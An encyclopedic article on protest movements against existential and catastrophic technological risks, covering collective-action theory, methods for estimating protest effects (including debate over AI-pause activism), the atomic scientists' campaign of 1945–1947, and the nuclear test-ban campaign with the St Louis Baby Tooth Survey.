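# Protest movements about existential risk and their dealings with governments and scientists

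## What these movements are and how their effects are judged

Protest movements about existential risk are organised public campaigns against technologies that their members believe could destroy civilisation. The earliest began in 1945, when some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb set out to warn the public about it. Later campaigns opposed nuclear tests, gene-splicing experiments, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, new missiles in Europe and fossil fuels. Since 2023, several groups have demanded a pause in, or a ban on, the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The movements' methods range from petitions and lobbying to courting mass arrest. It is much harder to establish what they achieved than what they did, because campaigners have had reason to overstate their influence and governments have had reason to deny it.

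An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic technological risk is broader and covers very large harm from a technology, whether or not it could end humanity. An all-out nuclear war may be both, while a reactor meltdown is catastrophic but not existential.

A social movement is sustained, organised collective action, partly outside formal institutions, that seeks or resists change. The requirement that action be sustained excludes some protests. On the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary in 2023, a local peace group marched to the Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes components for nuclear weapons. In *How to Save the World*, a study of protest against nuclear weapons, the sociologist David Meyer writes that he could make out no more than a couple of dozen people in the group's own photographs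 and found no visible response from the federal government. He does not consider an event like this a movement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the most widely accepted account defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. The philosopher John Rawls gives this definition in the text reproduced as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, and adds that protesters need not break the law they object to. Someone who stays on the street during a compulsory civil defence drill because she objects to the drill is disobeying directly. The three activists who cut through the fences at Y-12 in 2012 were disobeying indirectly, since they did not object to the law of trespass. Protesters developed their justifications for such acts as they went along, most fully in Britain after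 1960.

Writers on existential risk often call the campaign for nuclear disarmament the first movement concerned with such risk, although the term came into use only in the 2000s. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that the idea had great influence in the twentieth century, but that people spoke simply of nuclear war, then the one dominant danger. The label describes the movement's underlying fear better than it describes each demand. Some opponents of missile defence in the 1960s wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence, while others in the same marches wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

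### Why they are hard to form

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless they are compelled to or receive a private reward for contributing. He argued that this is true even when everyone agrees about the goal.

Small numbers show why. Suppose ten people live under the same danger. A day's campaigning costs the person who does it £20, and it reduces the danger by an amount worth £5 to each of the ten. The day is well worth it for the group, which gains £50. For one member the sums look like this:

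| | The other nine campaign | Nobody else campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| She campaigns | £50 − £20 = £30 | £5 − £20 = −£15 |
| She stays at home | £45 | £0 |

Staying at home leaves her £15 better off in either column. But if all ten reason this way, each gets nothing instead of the £30 they might have had, which is the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the conditions that tend to produce it: a member's benefit depends mainly on what others do, she would probably lose more than she gained by contributing, and her choice has little effect on theirs.

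Olson expected large groups to fare worse than small ones, which would be a bad sign for a cause whose beneficiaries include everyone alive. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, showed that this depends on what the group wants. If each day's £50 of benefit had to be divided among a hundred people, each would get 50 pence and have more reason to stay at home. But a law or treaty takes the same effort to campaign for however many people it protects, so each member of a group of a hundred would still gain £5.

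A larger group is also more likely to include someone willing and able to provide the good alone. Oliver and Marwell supposed that one person in a hundred has enough interest and money to do so. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for a group of 10, about 63% for 100, and near certainty for 1,000. When people must pool their money, differences in how much they will give reduce the number of contributors needed. If everyone gives $5, raising $125 takes 25 contributors, whatever the size of the group. If the sums vary moderately around that average, a group of 100 needs only its 20 most generous members, and a group of 10,000 needs 16.

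Oliver and Marwell call this core of committed or well-placed people a critical mass. They allow one exception, which they think is common. The size of the group makes no difference when a collective good requires more than anyone can or will contribute. This may be true of abolishing nuclear weapons, but it usually isn't true of stopping a single experiment.

Existential risks make the problem worse in ways that Olson's calculation leaves out. The harm has mostly not happened yet, and Meyer points out that nuclear weapons are remote from most people's lives. Part of the loss would also fall on people not yet born, who cannot protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that old and rich people who pass the harms of climate change to later generations are not worse off as a result, which makes it "worse than" a free-rider problem at the level of individuals. Nuclear war differs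 because it would kill people alive now.

Yet people do campaign. Olson explained this by private rewards, such as the cheap insurance that came with joining a trade union, but such rewards explain little about why people join a march in the rain. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the problem gives the example of the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, which had hundreds of members, hardly any of whom can have had a personal stake in the death penalty. Olson conceded in a footnote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups, and movements against existential risk have much in common with such groups.

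Free riding does still occur among protesters. In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) report a field experiment they ran during Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement. They gave some subjects accurate information about how many others planned to join a protest. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go.

### How they form anyway

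Sociologists have offered three main accounts, which differ in what they expect to see.

One theory starts from resources and existing networks. On this view, grievances are always plentiful, while money, staff, time and personal contacts vary. It predicts that a movement will begin among people who already belong to an institution, such as a laboratory or a church, and that it will last about as long as its organisations do. Oliver and Marwell cite a study of American campuses in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations. The early nuclear campaign also fits the theory, because the scientists of the wartime bomb project knew one another and knew about the danger before anyone else did. Meyer observes that well-funded groups can reach officials but become slow to change their claims and tactics, while small, committed groups can take dramatic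 action cheaply but seldom get a hearing.

Another explanation is based on the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system that make it more or less open to outside pressure and able to carry out decisions. Meyer argues that nuclear protest grows when experts and politicians disagree among themselves, which can happen after a new weapon is introduced or arms talks break down. The losing side then appeals to the public, more out of desperation than faith in democracy. Meyer also expects protest to fade once the government appears to be managing the problem, even if the problem remains. After the 1963 treaty ended most above-ground nuclear tests, for example, the movement shrank even though the total number of tests rose as testing continued underground.

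The third candidate is framing, the way a movement presents a problem, its cause and its remedy. If framing is decisive, whether people protest against a danger should depend on how it is described, and no disaster should be necessary. The usual example is European protest against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. No accident had shown the crops to be dangerous, and opponents talked more about injustice and the conduct of particular companies than about the degree of risk.

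These accounts are compatible, and most cases show something of each, but they differ on when movements should grow. If resources matter most, a movement should grow after its organisations do. If opportunity matters most, it should grow after a shock to policy, even where the organisations are small, and if framing matters most, it should grow after a new message. Meyer favours opportunity, arguing that changes in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall of nuclear protest than new tactics and claims do. His evidence is mostly American and concerns one technology, but nuclear protest is the best-documented case.

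### How researchers judge effects

A movement's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the protest. For a single outcome it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

**effect = P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest)**

Suppose a government had a 60% chance of cancelling a weapon given the protests, and would have had a 35% chance without them. The protests' effect is then 25 percentage points. Researchers can observe only whether the government cancelled the weapon, so they have to estimate both probabilities indirectly.

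Archives provide the most direct evidence of how a decision was made, since minutes, letters and diaries can show whether officials discussed protest. Politicians rarely credit protesters, least of all on national security, so Meyer thinks that memoirs and interviews with officials provide little evidence of influence. He recommends tracking things that leave a record, such as military doctrine, spending and arms talks, and inferring influence from changes that are hard to explain without the protest. This is difficult because a protest's effects may depend on events many years earlier. Historians can connect the civil rights march at Selma in 1965 with the Voting Rights Act of that year, but Selma is hard to imagine without the bus boycott a decade earlier or the long run of court cases before that. Inference of this kind also tends to miss protests whose only success was to prevent something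 worse.

Polls taken before and after a protest show whether opinion changed, but not why. Most Swedes favoured a national atomic bomb in the 1950s, and opposition was widespread in the 1960s. A campaign against the bomb took place in between, and it may have caused this change or resulted from it.

Natural experiments try to avoid that circularity by using something that affects protest but has no other link to the outcome. The most common choice is rain. It keeps people at home, so researchers compare places that had unexpected rain on the day of a national protest with places that stayed dry. In *Do Protests Work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) reviewed five studies, most of which used this method. Where it rained on the conservative Tea Party protests of April 2009, the Republican share of the vote at a later election was about 1.5 percentage points lower. As a check, the researchers repeated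 the analysis for 627 other dates, and rain on almost none of them had as large an apparent effect. A study of the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 failed the same kind of check, because rain in a fortnight about a month before the protests predicted the vote nearly as well as rain during them, and Dickens left the study out of his pooled results.

Dickens concluded that protests very probably work in certain contexts, and put his confidence at 90%, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. His estimate of votes gained per protester pooled only two studies, and when he added two hypothetical unpublished studies that found no effect, the result was no longer statistically significant (the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.11). He also disclosed a donation to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and said that he would prefer to find that protests work. All five studies concern large,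 nationwide American protests, and they mostly measure votes and opinion. None directly tested whether protest changes government policy, and the research group Social Change Lab had expressed low confidence on that point in an earlier review. Comparing rainy and dry counties also could not show whether protesters helped to bring about an arms treaty, because the same treaty applies to every county.

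### The published estimates

Effects on the largest outcomes therefore have to be estimated by informed judgement. The most explicit attempt is *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name charlieh943. It responds to the claim that societies never refuse a powerful technology, and gives a range for the effect of protest on eleven outcomes, counting open letters and public advocacy as protest.

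| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) | Other causes that the essay names |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard test of sunlight-reflecting technology | 30–60 | None |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British project | 10–30 | Conflict of interest over a patent |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 | Cost; doubts about deterrent value |
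| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 | American diplomacy and funding |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 | None |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 | None |
| Specific British emissions reductions, 2019 | 40–70 | None |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident |
| First national bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 | New scientific evidence |
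| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 | Scientists inside government; profitable substitutes |
| Europe's de facto moratorium (temporary halt) on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 | Hostile press coverage after unrelated food and cloning stories |

The 20 to 40% figure for Reagan is an estimate of how many percentage points the protests added to the probability that he would change course, not the probability itself. If the chance was 70% with the protests, it would have been between 30 and 50% without them. At least one reader, Jamie Harris, found the notation baffling. Another, Jobst Heitzig, found a mistake in the essay's original definition of the effect, which was 100% minus the probability without protest. This treated an event that happened as though it had been certain to happen. If a government had a 70% chance of acting anyway and protest raised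 it to 80%, that formula gives an effect of 30 points instead of 10. The writer accepted the point and edited the essay.

The ranges have little support, since they are one person's judgement after two to four hours of reading on each case. The writer acknowledges this, and says that he is not certain of his reading of the history and has taken part in several AI protests. He looked for technologies that societies had restrained and where protest might have played a part, so his list leaves out the failures and cannot show how often protest works. The blank entries in the last column are another reason for caution, because the essay does not weigh the change of leadership in Moscow that came between Reagan's change of tone and the treaties.

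The general pattern is more believable than any single number. Estimates are high where the target was small and the decision came soon after the pressure. For example, Harvard's advisers put SCoPEx on hold about a month after an open letter from the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups. Estimates are low for treaties, as they probably should be, because the chances of successive steps multiply. If protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of course by 30 percentage points, and that change raised the chance of the treaties by 33 points, then protest raised the chance of the treaties by only about 10 points (0.30 × 0.33), unless it also affected them in some other way.

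Critics doubted that any of this applies to AI. Mikhail Samin replied in December 2023 that none of the earlier campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers had not seen any of those technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. He argued that getting governments to treat it like CFCs would take a clear scientific consensus on the danger, and that activists who drew the wrong lessons from the campaign against genetically modified crops could do more harm than good. Another reader pointed out that nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, CFCs and modified crops were all in use before anyone rejected them, and that it might be too late to reject a sufficiently powerful AI after its first use.

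The writer conceded some of this but not all of it. He noted that American biotechnology firms spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and that a 2010 German law extending the lives of nuclear plants was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners, yet both industries lost. Some Swedish politicians had also thought the bomb uniquely important to national security. He agreed that AI may matter more strategically than any of these, and he acknowledged in the essay that universities, which ran both of the cancelled sunlight experiments, yield to public pressure more easily than large companies. In his replies to readers, he said that few powerful politicians supported a pause, and that for the time being protest was more likely to raise public awareness of AI risk than to bring about a pause.

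## The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945–1947

The scientists who began the first of these campaigns had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the atomic bomb, at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them began to ask what the bomb was now for.

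### Objections inside the project

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret paper for the War Department. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start; the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They also saw no technical defence. Without an international agreement, the only protection they could suggest was to scatter American cities and industries.

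The Franck Report opposed bombing Japan without warning on strategic as much as moral grounds. An international agreement to control nuclear weapons would depend on trust, and nobody would trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. The scientists proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was out of reach, they thought any use of the bomb, even a demonstration, would be a mistake, because it would start an arms race that the United States had every reason to delay. They described a catastrophic danger rather than an existential one, since they thought Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack.

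Franck took the paper to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had ignored the lives a quick victory might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read any of it. On 1 June, his advisers on the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior scientists who advised the Interim Committee, including Compton and Lawrence, wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that they had no special competence in political and military problems.

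Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed with him. At Oak Ridge the military stopped the petition as a security risk, and at Los Alamos the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, insisted that it go through official channels and did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), an assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. In later lists, the Army sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed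 the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

*Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) suggests that the bombings might not have happened had the administration taken Franck's advice. That may be true, but there was little chance that the administration would take it. The scientists could reach decision-makers only through officials who disagreed with them, and secrecy kept them from going to Congress or the press. After Hiroshima, the bomb's existence was no longer secret, so they could go to both.

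### The defeat of the May–Johnson bill

After the bombings, scientists formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites. The War Department asked them to keep quiet, and for two months they mostly did. On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced an atomic energy bill that the War Department had drafted. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *liminal 1946* (2013) that Groves and his colleagues assumed Congress would simply accept it.

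Of the sources used here, Katherine Drueding's thesis *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) gives the fullest account of the bill, though it relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement. The bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. The commission would have controlled ores, plants, technical information and all research involving nuclear fission, whatever its scale. Breaking its security rules could have brought ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

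The scientists argued that secrecy would cripple research, that civilians should be in charge, and that the bill made no allowance for international control. The last point troubled them most. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said that a foreign scientist reading the bill would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". The movement's slogan, quoted by the science writer Daniel Garisto, was "No secret; no defense; world control!", which fairly summarized Franck's argument. The phrase "military control" described the bill less exactly because, as Drueding points out, the bill neither required nor barred officers in the two top posts. The scientists were guessing, not unreasonably, at who would fill them.

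May's committee heard only supporters of the bill before closing its hearings on 9 October after a single day. Two days later Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram, which angered many of the younger scientists. Herbert Anderson of Los Alamos wrote that he believed "these worthy men were duped". After protests, May allowed a second day on 18 October, when Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Compton also criticised its secrecy rules. Oppenheimer still wanted the bill passed quickly, with an amendment to protect research.

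By the end of the month the main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington and to meet senators three times a week. The scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it had a small office and one secretary. Only six of the 23 delegates in Washington that November were 35 or older. Scientists who stayed home wrote to newspapers and urged the public to write to Congress, and the Chicago group enlisted the law professor Edward Levi to criticise the bill. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, joined the campaign for civilian control.

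In *Life* magazine, three Chicago scientists argued that they had a responsibility to warn people about the danger because they had helped create it. *The Atomic Age*, a TIME article from the same weeks, reported that some scientists had talked of violating Army security rules to force a showdown. Their campaign relied instead on testimony, dinners with politicians and many telegrams. Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill before the end of November, after an assistant, John Snyder, gave him a critical analysis of it. By December, opposition in the Senate was so strong that the bill never came up for discussion there.

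### What the scientists wanted and what they got

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. He chaired a special Senate committee, and scientists taught its members basic physics. On 20 December he introduced a bill that met nearly all of the scientists' objections.

The campaign was going well until 16 February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Letters supporting the bill quickly dwindled. Groves blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaks, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to examine everything the new commission did. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won General Eisenhower's backing for limits on the military's role and negotiated a narrower version of the proposal with Vandenberg. In April a Senate committee renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination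 of Information" as "Control of Information". The House added 71 amendments. Negotiators from the two chambers removed some of them, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on 1 August.

| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon's first bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission; full-time administrator, possibly an officer | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
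| Formal military role | None required; officers eligible for the top posts | None | Liaison committee with a right of appeal to the President; an officer heads the weapons division |
| Information | Commission may ban release of anything | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty for disclosure | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
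| Future international agreements | No provision | Override the law | Override the law |

The scientists got their way on who would run atomic energy, but not on secrecy. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Information could therefore be secret from the moment someone thought of it, without any official having classified it. The maximum penalty was death, which was harsher than in the bill the scientists had defeated, though it applied only if a jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone seeking access. Any future treaty would override the Act, but the Act barred exchanges with other countries on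 industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

FAS's *Our History* credits the Federation with helping to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept the arsenal under civilian control. But the Act let the President transfer weapons to the armed forces, and the military acquired custody of nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The President kept control over their use.

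### International control

Most of the scientists saw domestic law as a first step. They wanted an international authority to prevent an arms race, and some wanted a world government. In February 1946 a group that included the physicist Isidor Rabi publicly proposed that the United States stop making bombs and fissionable material to show good faith in the coming negotiations. This was an early call for a moratorium on a dangerous technology.

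The State Department gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its members included Oppenheimer, who was its chief scientist, and the telephone executive Chester Barnard. The board set out its plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The board thought that inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because the same materials could be used for power and for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous stages, from uranium mines to the plants that made fissionable material, and license safer work to individual countries. If a government seized a plant, the seizure would warn other countries.

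Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons before agreeing on controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and by the spring of 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

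Baruch's terms made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed anyway, since Stalin's government was already working on its own bomb. The scientists could lobby American senators, but they had no comparable way to reach the Soviet government, and no independent movement in the Soviet Union could put pressure on it.

### The use of fear

The scientists tried to reach the public instead, mainly through *One World or None*, a 1946 book of essays edited by Dexter Masters and Katharine Way, who had signed Szilard's petition. In it the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined similar destruction in New York. Compton's introduction told readers that they faced a "clear choice" between catastrophic conflict and reorganising the world to prevent war. The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 by saying that he was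 writing to frighten people and that he was frightened himself.

The case for this approach was that people had to grasp the danger before they would accept anything as drastic as international ownership of uranium mines. But a reader who believed that one bomb could destroy New York might want world government, or might want more American bombs and the removal of suspect scientists. Meyer says this first wave of concern ended when fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. By 1951 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, had come to think that scientists trying to frighten people into reason had frightened many into hatred instead. Given Stalin's conduct and the spy cases, the scare campaign was probably not the main cause of that change, but it had done little to prevent it.

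Members of the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the movement's most durable creation, in 1945, and Rabinowitch edited it. It published a censored version of the Franck Report in May 1946. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had also signed Szilard's petition, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight for the cover of the June 1947 issue. She chose the time because it looked right on the page. The editors later began moving the hands to show how serious they judged the danger to be, and the Doomsday Clock became far better known than the magazine. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 90 seconds in 2023.

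### Decline

The scientists had accepted security rules in exchange for a civilian commission, and those rules soon affected them. From 1947, people who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes had growing trouble getting the clearances that many of them needed to do their jobs. The House Committee on Un-American Activities pursued Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, over alleged associations with spies. Investigators never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

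In the summer of 1946 the movement's public information committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove any possible communist influence. Members began receiving internal memos with instructions to separate political opinions from scientific facts. Some members also lost patience with the commission they had campaigned for. *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a 1948 letter in which the physicist Louis Ridenour accused the commission of being afraid to upset conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

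The Federation still had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, but by 1950 the wider movement had largely collapsed for lack of money and political support. Scientists later issued public warnings in other forms, including the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, the Pugwash conferences that grew out of it, and the 1975 Asilomar meeting on gene-splicing.

### How much expert standing mattered

Because they had built the bomb, the scientists got a hearing that few first-time lobbyists get. Senators writing a law about atomic energy needed someone to explain the subject to them. But supporters of the May–Johnson bill had at least as much standing. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence were more eminent than nearly anyone in the Federation, and about two hundred people in the Los Angeles area, many of them from universities and observatories, signed a letter supporting the bill.

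The timing also suggests that expertise doesn't fully explain the scientists' influence. They had the same expertise in March 1946 as in December 1945, but they won most of what they asked for before the Canadian spy case and lost ground after it. This fits Meyer's view that political openings matter more than a movement's qualities. In the autumn of 1945 the experts were divided, the Army had overreached by rushing its bill, and an ambitious senator was looking for a cause. The scientists' task was also easier then, because blocking a bill takes less support than passing one.

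The scientists probably made the most difference to the May–Johnson bill, which had seemed likely to pass until they objected. It is harder to say how much they added to the case for a civilian commission once Truman and Eisenhower favoured one. They cared most about international control and helped put a serious plan before the United Nations, but there is little sign that they brought an agreement closer.

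## The campaign against nuclear weapons tests, 1954–1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the yield was 15 million tons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind shifted, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands. According to *The Bravo Accident*, 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen were significantly exposed to radiation. The fishermen were the crew of the Lucky Dragon, which was about 85 miles from the test. One of them died that September, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that radiation certainly played a role in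 his death.

The atomic scientists had warned people about a future war, but after Bravo people could worry about fallout that was already coming down. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and each one threw radioactive material high into the air. Rain and snow gradually brought it down on places far from any test site, including Chicago in 1955.

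Strontium-90, which the body treats much like calcium, caused the most alarm. Grass takes it up from the soil, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk and store the strontium in their bones and teeth. Unlike nuclear war, fallout was already reaching people. It could not have ended civilisation, but many campaigners saw a test ban as a first step towards preventing a nuclear war, which might have done so.

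### New organisations

The reaction was quickest in Japan, where contaminated tuna had reached the markets. In the spring of 1954 women in the Suginami district of Tokyo began a petition against hydrogen bombs. It spread across the country, and its organisers reported tens of millions of signatures.

In the United States the main organisation was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Several experienced peace activists conceived it in 1957 and persuaded Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker leader, to chair it. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes it as a publicity and lobbying organisation. SANE announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. A later advertisement showed the childcare expert Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." *Nuclear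 Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article, puts SANE's membership at about 25,000. In May 1960 thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden for its rally, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations.

SANE left lawbreaking to others. Meyer notes that SANE and the smaller Committee for Non-Violent Action deliberately specialised, with SANE working through institutions and the committee outside them. In 1958 Albert Bigelow, a former naval officer, tried to sail a small boat into the Pacific test area, although the government had made it a crime for Americans to enter.

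The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in Britain in early 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, which was much more than SANE asked for. Thousands of its supporters marched at Easter between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. The campaign later split over whether to break the law.

Women Strike for Peace began after the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing in 1961. On 1 November, women in dozens of American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. They framed their protest as mothers' concern about fallout in their children's milk. This made them harder to dismiss as unqualified, because the objection required no expertise in physics or nuclear strategy.

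### The part scientists played

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Unlike the Franck Report, it warned of existential risk in the strict sense, saying that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The chemist Linus Pauling asked only for a treaty to stop tests. His petition, released in 1958, carried the names of 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, 2,875 of them American. So many signatures made it harder for officials to treat concern about fallout as the view of a few eccentrics, but they could not settle how dangerous fallout was, because most scientists are not experts on radiation.

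Others preferred to talk in private. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project before it produced a bomb, helped to start a series of conferences for scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The first took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Through the Pugwash conferences, Western scientists were able to reach people who could speak to the Soviet government, which the Federation of American Scientists had been unable to do in 1946. The conferences' influence is hard to measure, partly because Soviet participants could not openly oppose their government.

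A group in St Louis, Missouri, set out to collect evidence with the public's help. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that scientists could use children's milk teeth to measure how much radioactive material they had absorbed. The Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and local residents had formed that April, took up the idea in December.

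The committee's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, describes how volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and families filled in details about the child and sent in the tooth. Children's television programmes helped, and the mayor declared a Tooth Survey Week in 1960, when 10,000 teeth arrived in one month. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the collection. The federal government, which was also carrying out the nuclear tests, paid for the laboratory at Washington University's dental school with a grant of $197,454.

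Teeth suited the purpose because the crown does not replace its minerals once it has formed, so each tooth is a permanent record of what the child, and to some extent the mother, ate and drank while it was forming. Reiss published the first large set of results in *Science* in 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* drew on 20,439 teeth and reported that teeth and bones growing in the same conditions took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. Researchers could therefore use a lost baby tooth to estimate how much strontium-90 was in the child's skeleton.

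Harold Rosenthal, who ran the laboratory, later worked out the relation between teeth and milk. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, he gives it as:

**strontium-90 in tooth = K × strontium-90 in milk**

Both amounts are in picocuries per gram of calcium, and a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute. For the incisors of bottle-fed children, K was 0.63, so milk with 10 picocuries would produce a tooth with about 6.3. Incisors from St Louis children averaged 2.19 picocuries for those born in 1956, 2.79 for 1957 and 3.46 for 1958. The average reached 10.6 for those born in late 1963 and early 1964. Compared with children in St Louis, those in California had about half as much, and those in East Texas and New Orleans had about a fifth more.

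Accounts of the overall rise differ. Becker Medical Library's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* reports a hundredfold increase between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a fiftyfold increase between 1950 and 1963. The ratio depends heavily on the starting figure, which was close to zero. Early St Louis analyses found 0.18 picocuries in the teeth of children born in 1949, which would make the increase to the peak about sixtyfold.

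These large increases cannot have influenced the treaty of 1963, because children usually lose their first incisors at six or seven, and those born at the peak kept theirs until about 1970. In the summer of 1963 the researchers could have known little about children born after 1957, and the rise up to that birth year was about fifteenfold. The Becker library states that early results helped persuade President Kennedy to negotiate, but it cites no record that he considered them. The evidence that the results played a part in ratification is better, because the physician Eric Reiss presented them to the Senate in support of the treaty.

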